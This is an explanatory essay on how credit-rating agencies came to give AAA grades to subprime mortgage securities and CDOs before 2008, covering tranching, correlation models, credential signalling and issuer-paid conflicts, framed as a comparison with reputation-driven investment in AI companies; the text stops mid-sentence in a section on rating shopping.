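# Credit-Rating Failures Before 2008 and the Use of Reputation in Funding Unproven AI Companies

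## What a credential is, and the two markets compared

A credit rating is a graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue nearly all of them. In the years before 2008 they gave AAA, their highest grade, to thousands of securities built from risky home loans, and within a few years cut many of those grades to "junk". Few buyers had looked at the loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, concluded in 2011 that investors and large financial companies had "blindly relied" on the agencies to judge risk for them.

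Some critics of the AI boom now cite the episode as a warning. Investors have put large sums into AI companies that had no product, and much of the information they had was about reputation: who the founders were, which well-known funds had already bought shares, and how confident insiders sounded. Whether the warning is fair depends on how much a buyer can learn from a credit rating or a good reputation, and on how the two markets work.

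### Bonds and ratings

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The issuer, usually a company or a government, takes the money now and promises to pay interest on fixed dates and return the original sum at the end. An issuer that misses a payment is in default, and the holders may then recover most of their money or very little. At best, an investor who holds a bond to the end receives what the issuer promised, so analysts focus almost entirely on the chance of default.

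S&P and Fitch grade that chance from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to C, with D for debt already in default. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on, down to C. Ratings of BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative grade, or junk. At a Senate hearing on the agencies, Senator Carl Levin put the historical expected loss at under 0.05% for AAA investments and under 1% for BBB (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). John Moody began issuing bond ratings in 1909, and the two firms that later merged into S&P followed in 1916 and 1922 (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010).

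### Mortgages turned into securities

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone whose credit record is too weak for an ordinary mortgage. The lender charges more interest to make up for the risk. Many subprime loans of the 2000s began with low payments that rose after two or three years. The borrowers counted on refinancing (taking out a new loan to pay off the old one) before the payments rose, which works as long as house prices climb. In 2006, lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put at 23.5% of all mortgages made that year.

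Most of these lenders sold the loans to investment banks, which pooled thousands at a time and sold securities that paid out of the borrowers' monthly payments. These are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or RMBS. They are appealing because one household's default hardly matters among several thousand, provided the households don't all default for the same reason.

The bank divided the claims on the pool into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. A pool of $100 million might have a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $15 million and a top one of $80 million. Losses of $3 million would fall wholly on the bottom tranche. Losses of $12 million would wipe out the bottom tranche and take $7 million from the middle one, but holders of the top tranche would still receive everything due to them. They would lose money only if losses passed $20 million. All the tranches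 draw on the same loans and differ only in the order of payment, so a tranche is not, as Levin pointed out, a separate collection of better mortgages.

Tranches rated below AAA could be hard to sell. The collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, solved that problem for the banks by creating what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called a new source of demand for these tranches. A CDO pools other debts, which before 2008 were often the riskier tranches of RMBS. The bank divides this pool into tranches too, and some of these again received AAA ratings. Levin gave the example of a CDO holding BBB securities from 100 different mortgage pools. A buyer would have had to read a few hundred thousand files to check every loan behind it.

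### Venture funds

A venture fund buys shares in young private companies. Most of its money comes from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, which commit it for about ten years and let the fund's managers choose the companies. The managers typically take a yearly fee of about 2% and a fifth of any profit.

The companies raise money in funding rounds, often a year or two apart. In each round, a company sells new shares, usually to several funds. One of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price, which implies a valuation for the whole company. If the investors pay $20 million for a tenth of it, the valuation is $200 million, although nobody has paid that much for the company and perhaps nobody would. The valuation is based on what a few buyers agreed to pay for a small part, sometimes before the company has sold any products or services.

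Most of these investments lose money. The product may not work, too few people may want it, a larger firm may copy it, or the company may run out of cash. Fund managers plan for these losses. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve return nothing, seven return what the fund put in, and one returns thirty times as much. The fund has turned $200 million into $370 million. A bond investor with the same twelve failures would lose a large part of the $200 million, because no bond pays thirty times its price.

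### What a buyer learns from a credential

Inspection is slow and expensive in both markets, and a company without a product may have little to inspect. Investors therefore rely on credential-based signals, meaning grades, titles, track records or endorsements that they use instead of inspecting the investment itself. Examples include an AAA rating, a founder's earlier success, and the name of a famous fund on the list of shareholders.

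Direct inspection means reading the loan files, running the software or telephoning the customers. Under a guarantee, someone else pays if the thing fails, so the buyer only needs to check that the guarantor has the money and that a court would enforce the promise. A rating agency that grades a bond AAA owes the holder nothing if the bond defaults, and a famous fund owes nothing to the investors its name attracted if the company fails. The fund does lose its own stake, which matters, but it doesn't cover anyone else's losses.

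Stahl and Strausz (2017) found that certification works as an inspection when the buyer pays for it and as a signal when the seller does. When sellers can pay for certification, buyers also suspect that a seller without a certificate has something to hide.

Probability theory has an exact rule for what a credential is worth:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(credential | good) / P(credential | bad)

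Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds that a candidate is good before the investor sees the credential, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(credential | good) is the share of good candidates who hold the credential, and P(credential | bad) is the share of bad candidates who do. How much an investor can learn from the fact that a candidate holds the credential depends only on the ratio of these two shares.

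In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good. If 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones hold the credential, it has 90 good holders and 270 bad ones. Good candidates are three times as likely as bad ones to hold it, so the odds that a holder is good are 3:9 rather than the initial 1:9, which is a 25% chance. If 80% of the bad candidates hold it instead, there are 720 bad holders, and the chance falls to about 11%, barely above the 10% that the investor started with. Good candidates still hold the credential as often as before, so an investor who remembers only that successful people nearly always had it will not notice the change.

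Buyers in the two markets need very different ratios. Suppose nine in ten securities on offer are sound and a pension fund wants to be 99.9% sure that the one it buys is sound. The top grade must raise the odds from 9 to 999, a ratio of 111. If 90% of the sound securities earn that grade, fewer than 1% of the unsound ones may earn it. A venture investor gains a great deal from a credential with a ratio of 3, which raises the chance of success from 10% to 25%, unless the share price has risen to match.

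Bad candidates would like the credential as much as good ones, so something has to keep it from them. The classic answer is that the credential costs them more to get. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. Education of level y costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones y/2, and in the example it does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to workers who reach some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker will not study to that level if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and a stronger one will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so the employer can then sort the workers perfectly by their schooling.

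If costs are equal, all the workers make the same choice, so the choice doesn't sort them and the ratio is 1. Spence added that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, since its cost may vary with one ability and not another. By the same logic, having built and sold an advertising business may distinguish good managers from bad ones, but not people who can make an untested technology work from those who can't.

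In Spence's market, workers signal directly to employers, whereas ratings and endorsements come from third parties with their own interests. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

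Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, work through an extreme case in Lizzeri's spirit. Quality is high half the time, and buyers would pay ¼ for goods of unknown quality and nothing for goods they know to be bad. The certifier tests nothing and sells a certificate for ¼ to anyone who wants one. Every seller pays except the one who is sure the goods are bad, because buyers assume that anyone without a certificate is that seller. The buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and the certifier collects the entire gain.

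Something similar happens in the weaker of the two examples above. When 80% of bad candidates hold the credential, a holder has an 11% chance of being good, but someone without it has only about a 5% chance, so candidates will pay to get it. Heavy demand from candidates is therefore poor evidence that a credential helps the people who rely on it.

### What keeps the ratio high

A credential is more reliable when the certifier can see the facts that separate good from bad, loses something when it is wrong, and is independent of the party it judges, and when feedback comes soon enough for someone to correct mistakes.

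An honest certifier still needs access to good information. American schools often have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade, so the margin of error on a school's average score is as wide as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all schools, according to a finding cited by Dranove and Jin. Even an honest ranking of such schools therefore depends largely on luck. Certifying without much checking is worse. Dranove and Jin also report a study of TRUSTe, which issued seals of trustworthiness to websites in this way. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The ratio there was below 1, so a careful visitor should have trusted sites with the seal less.

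The usual penalty for error is a damaged reputation, but this deters certifiers less than it might seem to. Buyers may need years to tell an honest mistake from dishonesty, and Dranove and Jin describe a model in which a certifier reports accurately at first and then exploits the reputation it has built. A reputation for accuracy can also hurt a certifier's business. In the model of *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2017), greater accuracy attracts strong sellers but sometimes drives off weak ones, who also pay fees, so a certifier that cares about its reputation may choose to be less accurate.

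Certifiers that depend on sellers for business have a reason to be lenient. For example, a garage that tests exhaust fumes can gain customers by being known for easy passes, and many American motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to catch this. Making certifiers independent of sellers helps, though Dranove and Jin note that a financial analyst may still bias a report out of concern for a career.

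Buyers need feedback to discover that a ratio has fallen. In Spence's model, an employer sees what each worker produces some time after hiring and revises the wage offer for the next group. With a thirty-year mortgage or a ten-year venture fund, the results come much later, and buyers may have made many more purchases on the same credential by then. Spence also observed that if some kinds of applicant never enter the market, the employer gets no data that could contradict its beliefs about them. Likewise, an investor who backs only founders with the right background will never find out how the others would have done.

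### From 2000 to 2008

- 2000 to 2006: Investment banks underwrote nearly $2 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, according to S&P figures that Levin cited.
- 2006: House prices peaked and began to fall, and subprime borrowers found it harder to refinance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010) dates the sharp rise in defaults from the following year.
- January 2007: Nearly 10% of subprime loans were behind on payments, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the full report of Levin's Senate subcommittee.
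- July 2007: Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime RMBS within days of each other. Trading in such securities dried up.
- October 2007: Moody's began downgrading more than $10 billion of CDOs.
- 30 January 2008: S&P acted on over 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs in a single day. Levin called all of these downgrades; *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes a mixture of downgrades and warnings that a downgrade might follow.
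- September 2008: The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US government rescued the insurer AIG, and credit markets seized up.

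## How pools of subprime mortgages received AAA ratings

The agencies had used much the same procedure to rate the mortgage securities they downgraded in 2007 and 2008. A bank brought a pool of loans to an agency, and an analyst estimated how much the pool would lose. The agency then set each tranche's subordination, which is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche loses anything. With enough subordination, the top tranche could be rated AAA no matter how poor the loans were.

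### One deal at Moody's

Lowenstein (2008), in *Triple-A Failure*, followed a real deal that Moody's had picked for him and disguised as "Subprime XYZ". The pool held 2,393 subprime mortgages with a total face value of $430 million, an average of about $180,000 per loan. A West Coast lender had made the loans in early spring 2006 and taken them to an investment bank in New York. The bank set up a shell company to buy the loans with money raised by selling twelve classes of bonds, from Aaa down to Ba1, one step below investment grade.

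The bank sent Moody's an enormous spreadsheet about the loans and the borrowers' credit histories, which the analyst had one day to process. Moody's did not have the loan files, and nobody there spoke to the borrowers or checked what they had written on their applications. Claire Robinson, who ran asset-backed finance at Moody's, told Lowenstein that her staff were statisticians, not loan officers, and wanted to know what percentage of 1,000 such borrowers would repay their loans.

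Three-quarters of the borrowers had adjustable-rate loans and would need to refinance before their payments rose. About 43% had given no written proof of income. Nearly half had taken out a second loan at the same time, and the two loans together usually equalled the full supposed value of the house, so these borrowers had no money of their own in it. Moody's was reassured that 94% of the adjustable-rate borrowers said the house was their main home, because people in financial trouble usually give up a holiday home first. Nobody had checked those statements, and the lender later told Moody's that some of the buyers had never moved in.

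The next step was to estimate the pool's losses. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Moody's calculated an average expected loss from features of the loans, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In one example, increasing that ratio by ten percentage points raised the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Moody's then included the lender's reputation in the rating calculation by multiplying the estimated loss by a factor below one if it thought well of the lender and above one if it didn't.

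An average is not enough to rate a tranche, since the top tranches lose money only when losses are far above average. Moody's therefore assumed a spread around the average, narrower for pools with many loans in many regions, and drew a lognormal curve, on which moderate losses are common and very large ones are rare. For each tranche it then calculated

expected loss = sum of (L − C) × P(L), over every pool loss L greater than C

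where L is a possible loss on the pool in dollars, P(L) is its probability, and C is the loss that the tranches below can absorb. If the pool loses $3 million and C is $1 million, $2 million is left for the tranche and those above it to bear.

Moody's compared the result with a benchmark for each grade. An Aaa bond could have an expected loss over five years of no more than 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For Baa1, near the bottom of investment grade, the limit was $6,050. (S&P and Fitch graded the probability of default and not the expected loss, but investors treated the grades as roughly equivalent.)

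Limits this strict make the rating very sensitive to the estimate of expected loss. Suppose a pool has an expected loss of 5% with a standard deviation of 2.5%, and the top tranche has 20% subordination. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, they reach the tranche with a probability of about 0.08%. If the expected loss is really 10%, with a standard deviation of 5%, the probability is about 4.4%, more than fifty times as high.

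The analyst forecast that XYZ would lose 4.9% of its mortgage pool, about $21 million. Even the lowest-rated bonds could withstand pool losses of 7.25%, so the structure looked safe. Moody's later raised its loss estimate to between 14% and 16%.

Before the rating was final, the bank could still change the mix of loans or the sizes of the tranches. It wanted as little subordination as possible, because Aaa bonds pay the least interest and it needed to sell a lot of them to make a profit. The agencies gave bankers access to their models, and a former Moody's securitisation expert told Lowenstein that banks ran the numbers until they got a result they liked.

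This would cause trouble even if everyone involved were honest. When a model underweights a risk, loans with that risk need little extra subordination, so a bank that keeps looking for the cheapest acceptable pool will tend to collect them. Second loans may be an example. In 2007 Moody's found that a borrower's first and second loans combined predicted default better than the first loan alone. Lowenstein thought the agency hadn't accounted for this. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists the combined figure among the factors Moody's considered as of 2004, so it seems more likely that Moody's knew about the second loans and underestimated how much they mattered.

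Finally, the lead analyst presented the deal to a committee of other analysts and managers, who voted on the ratings and could depart from the model's results. Moody's rated XYZ in June 2006. The analyst then moved on to the next deal, and a separate team monitored XYZ.

### Why slicing can create safe debt

The arithmetic that turns a pool of doubtful loans into AAA bonds is sound. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains it with two loans. Each has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. An investment bank pools them and sells two tranches that promise $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the probability of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

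If the loans always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time and is no safer than a single loan. For the cases in between,

P(both default) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is each loan's probability of default and r is the default correlation, which is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always fail together. With p at 10% and r at 0.2, the senior tranche fails 2.8% of the time.

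The junior tranche fails 19% of the time if the loans are independent and 10% of the time if they default together. The two tranches' probabilities of failure add up to 20% whatever the correlation, because slicing only moves the risk from one holder to another. If the correlation is higher than assumed, the total risk is therefore the same, but the investors who paid for safety bear more of it than they expected.

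Pooling more loans lets the bank sell more safe debt. With three independent loans and three tranches, the top tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the bottom one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches safer than the loans. The bank can also pool two junior tranches from separate pairs of loans, each with a 19% chance of failing, and divide that pool in two. The new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time. A CDO made from the lower tranches of RMBS works in the same way, and its senior tranche's safety also depends on defaults being independent.

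### Correlation in a large pool

To analyze a pool of thousands of loans, an analyst must use the default probability of one loan to estimate the probability that a great many default together. The usual tool was the one-factor Gaussian copula. Coval and colleagues note that all three agencies used versions of the Gaussian copula in their CDO rating software. Moody's drew the loss curve directly for subprime RMBS, as it did for XYZ, but applying the copula to a pool of loans shows the effect of correlation clearly.

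Each loan i gets a score:

X_i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i

M stands for conditions that all the borrowers share, such as house prices. Z_i stands for borrower i's own luck, such as an illness or a lost job. Both are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all the draws are independent. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. A loan's score depends only on individual luck if ρ is 0 and only on shared conditions if ρ is 1.

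A loan defaults when its score is below the cut-off Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the loan's default probability. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which gives the x for a given probability. If p is 20%, the cut-off is −0.84, because a fifth of draws fall below that.

Now suppose that shared conditions turn out to be m, with negative values meaning bad times. Each loan then defaults with probability

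q(m) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × m) / √(1 − ρ) )

In a very large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly q(m). If the lender loses a fraction λ (lambda) of each defaulted loan, the pool loses λ × q(m). Losses reach a tranche with subordination S when q(m) is greater than S/λ. The probability of that is

P = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(S/λ)) / √ρ )

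For example, if 20% of the loans in a pool default on average and half of each defaulted loan is lost, the average loss is 10% of the pool. A top tranche with 20% subordination can withstand twice that loss, so it loses money only if more than 40% of the loans default. For a correlation of 0.10, the expression inside the outer brackets is (−0.842 + 0.949 × 0.253) / 0.316, or −1.90, so the probability that losses reach the top tranche is 2.9%.

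| Correlation ρ | Chance that losses reach the top tranche | Subordination needed to keep the chance at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 12.5% | 38% |

The three probabilities in the middle column correspond to ratings of about AA+, BBB+ and BB, based on Fitch's ten-year default rates for corporate bonds, which Coval and colleagues reproduce. The tranche drops from nearly the highest rating to junk even though no individual loan becomes riskier. An analyst who studied every borrower in the pool could therefore find no difference between the first row and the last.

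The right-hand column shows how much of every $100 million the bank can sell as top-tranche bonds. The amount falls from $80 million at a correlation of 0.05 to about $62 million at 0.30.

### Why CDOs multiplied the errors

The top tranche of an RMBS had some room for error, but the CDOs built from the lower tranches had very little, because those tranches were thin. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a typical RMBS in which the bottom 2% of the pool takes the first losses, the BBB tranche covers the next 3%, the A and AA tranches together cover the next 15%, and the AAA tranche covers the remaining 80%. The BBB tranche therefore starts to lose money once the pool's losses exceed 2%, and it is wiped out when they reach 5%.

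A typical CDO of such BBB tranches was 76% AAA, so its AAA tranche started to lose money once 24% of the collateral was gone. If every mortgage pool behind the CDO loses the same amount, this happens when mortgage losses reach just over 2.7%. At 3.5%, holders of the CDO's AAA tranche have lost about a third of their money, and at 5% they have lost everything. Holders of the original AAA mortgage tranches lose nothing until losses pass 20%. Subprime deals often had more protection than this below their lowest-rated bonds (7.25% in XYZ's case), and they also used spare interest to cover losses. With these protections, it takes higher mortgage losses to reach the CDO's AAA tranche, but the range between its first loss and a total loss is still narrow.

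Coval and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of small errors. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it did. The default correlation was 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. They divided every pool into a junior tranche for the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine (middle) tranche for the next 6%, and a senior tranche for the rest. Then they pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool at the same points. In the mortgage market, the first round of tranching corresponds roughly to RMBS and the second to CDOs.

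With these figures, the first-round mezzanine tranches were barely investment grade, but 94% of the second-round securities made from them were AAA. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time and rated all the securities again. The table leaves out the pluses and minuses attached to ratings.

| Tranche | Original assumptions | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
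|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| Second round, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B | C |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

When the default probability doubled from 5% to 10%, the expected payment fell by only 0.01% on the first-round senior tranche and by 8% on the first-round mezzanine tranche. It fell by half on the second-round mezzanine tranche, which had been rated AAA.

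Pooling tranches from 40 pools protects a buyer against bad luck in one or two of them, but not against an analyst underestimating defaults in all 40, because every mezzanine tranche then weakens at once. Coval and colleagues assumed zero correlation between pools throughout, which understated the risk, because American mortgage pools of the same year all depended on the same housing market. After 2007, AAA tranches of CDOs did fail far more often than AAA tranches of RMBS.

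### The assumptions behind CDO ratings

The two main inputs to a CDO's rating were the default probability of each security in it and the correlation between those securities. Gary Witt, a managing director in Moody's CDO group until 2005, explained the sources of both inputs in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010).

Until mid-2005, Moody's modeled a pool's collateral as a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently, and called this number the diversity score. Witt's example is a pool of 100 BBB bonds worth $1 million each, with a senior tranche of $70 million. If the diversity score is 10, the analyst treats the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million, each with a 5% chance of total loss. The senior tranche loses money only if at least four default, which happens about 0.1% of the time. With a score of 20, the probability of a loss to the senior tranche is about 1 in 30,000,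 which Witt called "clearly Aaa".

The score depended on the assumed default correlation. Witt's rule of thumb was that the score could not exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many securities were in the pool. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14% between two subprime securities, so a hundred of them counted as at most seven independent bonds. With seven bonds, the $70 million tranche would fail about 0.37% of the time, too often for an Aaa rating. Moody's therefore did penalise a CDO for holding only one kind of asset, but the penalty was too small if the real correlation was higher. At 28%, the pool would count as about four bonds, and the tranche would fail 1.4% of the time.

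Witt understood the correlations to be "educated guesses" based on conversations with analysts who covered the different kinds of security. Moody's had given a similar account in 2000, explaining that too few structured securities had defaulted to provide real evidence. Some of the guesses look odd in hindsight. For example, Moody's assumed a correlation of only 3% between securities backed by prime mortgages and those backed by subprime ones, although both depend on house prices.

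These figures date from a time when a CDO typically held a mixture of mortgages, credit card debts, aircraft leases and other assets. After heavy losses on aircraft leases and loans for mobile homes, CDO managers turned to mortgages, and the average diversity score of the riskier CDOs at Moody's fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. In June 2005 Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula, with new correlations based on more data. Witt considered it an improvement but had doubts, because the bell curve has "thin tails", meaning that it gives very low probabilities to extreme events such as nearly everything defaulting together. (The correlations in the copula are those between scores, like ρ above. Witt warned against comparing them directly with default correlations.)

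Witt accepts that the new correlations should have been higher, but he argues that much higher ones would have been hard to justify at the time. The historical data did not support them, and the extra interest investors demanded on Aaa CDOs had been falling for two years. This is a fair defense of the analysts, but it also means they had no good evidence for a grade that allows almost no error. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, Moody's eventually replaced its correlation assumptions with values two to three times as high.

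Moody's often did not know which securities a CDO would hold, since the manager could buy and sell them later, so it rated the rules that limited the manager's choices. Lowenstein describes a $750 million CDO from late 2006 that could put up to 80% of its money into subprime assets. Moody's rated three-quarters of the CDO's bonds triple-A. It estimated that the CDO could lose 2%, and later raised the estimate to 27%. Yuri Yoshizawa, who headed the group at Moody's, told Lowenstein that her staff were experts on structure and "not underlying-asset experts".

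The CDO group based its default probabilities on the grades that mortgage securities already had, so it was itself relying on a credential, issued by colleagues who had not seen the loan files. It used a standard table to convert each grade into a probability, including the 5% for BBB bonds in Witt's example. If such bonds actually default 20% of the time, the chance that the $70 million tranche loses money, with a diversity score of 10, rises from 0.1% to 12%.

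### House prices and loan records

The mortgage ratings depended most on future house prices. In 2003 Moody's introduced a model called M3, which ran every loan in a pool through 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. On average, house prices in the scenarios rose by about 4% a year. Moody's first used M3 only for better mortgages and phased in a subprime version in late 2006, too late to use in rating XYZ. The older model used by the analyst who rated XYZ also assumed rising prices. According to Lowenstein, this assumption was the main reason for the low loss forecast.

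Economists in Moody's forecasting business, which was separate from its rating agency, were more worried. In May 2006 one of them, Mark Zandi, warned that conditions seemed ripe for "some type of financial event". The agency rated XYZ after that warning and before October, when Zandi forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression.

In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*, Stein, who led the team that built the subprime version of M3, described how the model set the Aaa subordination. It took a pool's loss in the worst of 1,250 scenarios and multiplied it by a factor greater than two. The top tranche needed enough subordination to survive that loss, subject to further adjustments by the analysts. Stein's team chose the factor to match what Moody's analysts and committees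 believed about extreme losses, because the historical data "provided no guidance". Even the average losses implied by the data seemed too low to the analysts, so the team adjusted the model to treat the loans as riskier than the data suggested.

The interviewer asked why Moody's needed a model if the analysts' opinions decided the answer. Stein replied that the model let outsiders see what drove the ratings and helped Moody's rank deals consistently. He also thought the records were a good guide to how early repayment, default and loss affect one another, even if they were a poor guide to the size of the losses. These points are reasonable, and the adjustments did make the ratings stricter than the data alone would have. But the Aaa standard was still only as reliable as the analysts' judgment of how bad a disaster could be, and an investor who heard about 1,250 scenarios might well have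 thought it rested on more than that.

The default records for subprime mortgages were short and came from unusually good years. Subprime lending had been only $97 billion in 1996, a sixth of what it was ten years later, so most of the loans were recent. House prices had been rising for most of that time, which hid how risky the loans were. Demyanyk and Van Hemert, cited in Sornette and Woodard's *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009), found that subprime mortgages had been very risky ever since 2001. Many struggling borrowers had refinanced, and their old loans were recorded as repaid. Because the low default rates were partly a result of rising prices, a model fitted to them could not predict how the same borrowers would behave when prices fell.

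The agencies could have tightened their standards based on a forecast, but Witt explains that they rarely did because past data were almost always the only evidence that nobody could dispute. An analyst who expected trouble had no such data until the trouble had started.

Some of the borrowers' information was also false. Moody's required more subordination when borrowers had not documented their income, but the right amount depended on how many of them were lying, which the spreadsheet could not show. People inside the agencies knew about the problem. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reproduces an August 2006 email in which an S&P director wrote that there had been "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" for quite some time. Inflated appraisals were especially damaging because they made the loans look smaller relative to the value of the houses, which lowered the estimated losses.

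The rating agencies were slow to update their models. In April 2007 Moody's announced that it was revising its subprime model, which it had introduced in 2002, and noted that the market had "evolved considerably" since then. Witt recalls that S&P kept its old interest-rate assumptions until mid-2005, although rates had been rising since 2004. As he understood it, S&P therefore rated the riskier RMBS tranches higher than Moody's did.

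### Volumes and staff

From 2000 to 2007 Moody's rated 72,461 tranches of RMBS, worth $4.7 trillion, and 5,650 tranches of CDOs backed by mortgage and other asset-backed securities, worth $736 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated that 90% of the RMBS by value and 84% of the CDOs were Aaa. The RMBS figures include better mortgages as well as subprime ones. Coval and colleagues cite Fitch figures for 2007 showing that fewer than 1% of corporate issues were AAA, compared with about 60% of structured products worldwide.

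Slicing a mortgage pool is meant to produce a high share of AAA bonds, so a high share is not by itself a sign of error. But it meant that nearly all of the money depended on the agencies' estimates of rare, extreme losses, which they knew least about.

The number of experienced staff at Moody's did not keep up with the number of deals, which was growing by 50% a year. Witt estimates that the American derivatives team, which rated the CDOs, had about 80 analysts when he was a managing director in 2004 and 2005. Investment banks often hired away the best analysts, and Moody's replaced them with junior people who needed training. Witt once tried to recruit an experienced mathematician he knew to be very good, but his superior would not pay the extra $20,000 needed. The team also had no research staff of its own. When Witt decided that the diversity score no longer suited CDOs full of mortgages,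 he worked out a replacement late at night and at weekends. Moody's published it in August 2004 but used it for a different kind of CDO.

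## Who paid for the ratings and who was required to use them

The agencies' estimates of extreme losses ultimately depended on the judgment of analysts whose firms earned a fee from the bank selling the securities when a deal went ahead. Many buyers needed a high rating for legal reasons, whatever they thought of the analysis behind it.

### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest if they have a duty to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and an interest that could bias that judgment. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict even if the verdict is fair, so proving that a rating agency had a conflict doesn't prove that its ratings were biased. The agencies didn't deny having a conflict and, according to Levin, assured Congress that they could "manage" it.

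Four things could have biased the ratings. An agency paid by issuers may go easy on them to keep earning fees. Issuers can shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and hiring only the most favourable, which biases the published grades even if every agency is honest. An agency's managers may relax standards for all issuers to protect its market share. An analyst who hopes to work for a bank may not want to annoy the bankers there.

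The evidence about jobs is the weakest. Banks did hire many analysts from the agencies, as Witt complained, but a bank might want an analyst who was demanding, one who was pliable, or one who knew how the models worked. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) mentions reports that New York's attorney general was investigating eight large issuers for manipulating ratings, sometimes by reverse-engineering the models with help from former agency employees. That would have let a bank exploit an agency even if its current staff were honest.

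### How issuers came to pay

John Moody sold his ratings to investors in printed manuals, and for decades the other agencies also relied on subscriptions. Moody's and Fitch began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P followed a few years later. The economist Lawrence White has suggested reasons for the change. Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a manual that only one of them had bought. The railway company Penn Central collapsed in 1970, which frightened bond buyers and made other borrowers more eager to prove they were creditworthy. The agencies may also have realised that issuers would pay for ratings that regulated investors needed.

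The switch to charging issuers can't explain the failures of 2007 by itself. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying since the 1970s and that, until recently, upgrades were more common than downgrades. Subscribers also have a stake in the ratings, because an investor who already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded.

Structured finance (pooling and slicing debts) gave issuers much more power over the agencies. *Are All Ratings Created Equal* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of a bond issue, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond would have brought in at most $212,500, and the company might not have issued another for years, so S&P could risk losing its business. Mortgage securities came from a few banks that returned with deal after deal. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010)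 cites a sample of subprime RMBS collected by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals. For CDOs of subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92%.

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributed most of the increase to complex securities. At the peak of the market, structured finance brought in 44% of Moody's revenue and corporate bonds 32%, according to He and colleagues. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, and its operating margin stayed above 50% for six years.

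### Shopping among honest agencies

An agency typically collected its fee only if the issuer published the rating. A bank could therefore show a deal to all three agencies and pay only for the opinions it liked. Bolton and colleagues quote a 2008 newspaper interview in which Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". He added that investors don't know which agencies reviewed a deal but weren't hired to rate it.

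Suppose a bond deserves an A, and three agencies estimate its grade honestly. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, which is the step from A to A+, for example. If the bank publishes only the highest of the three opinions, the average error in the published rating is

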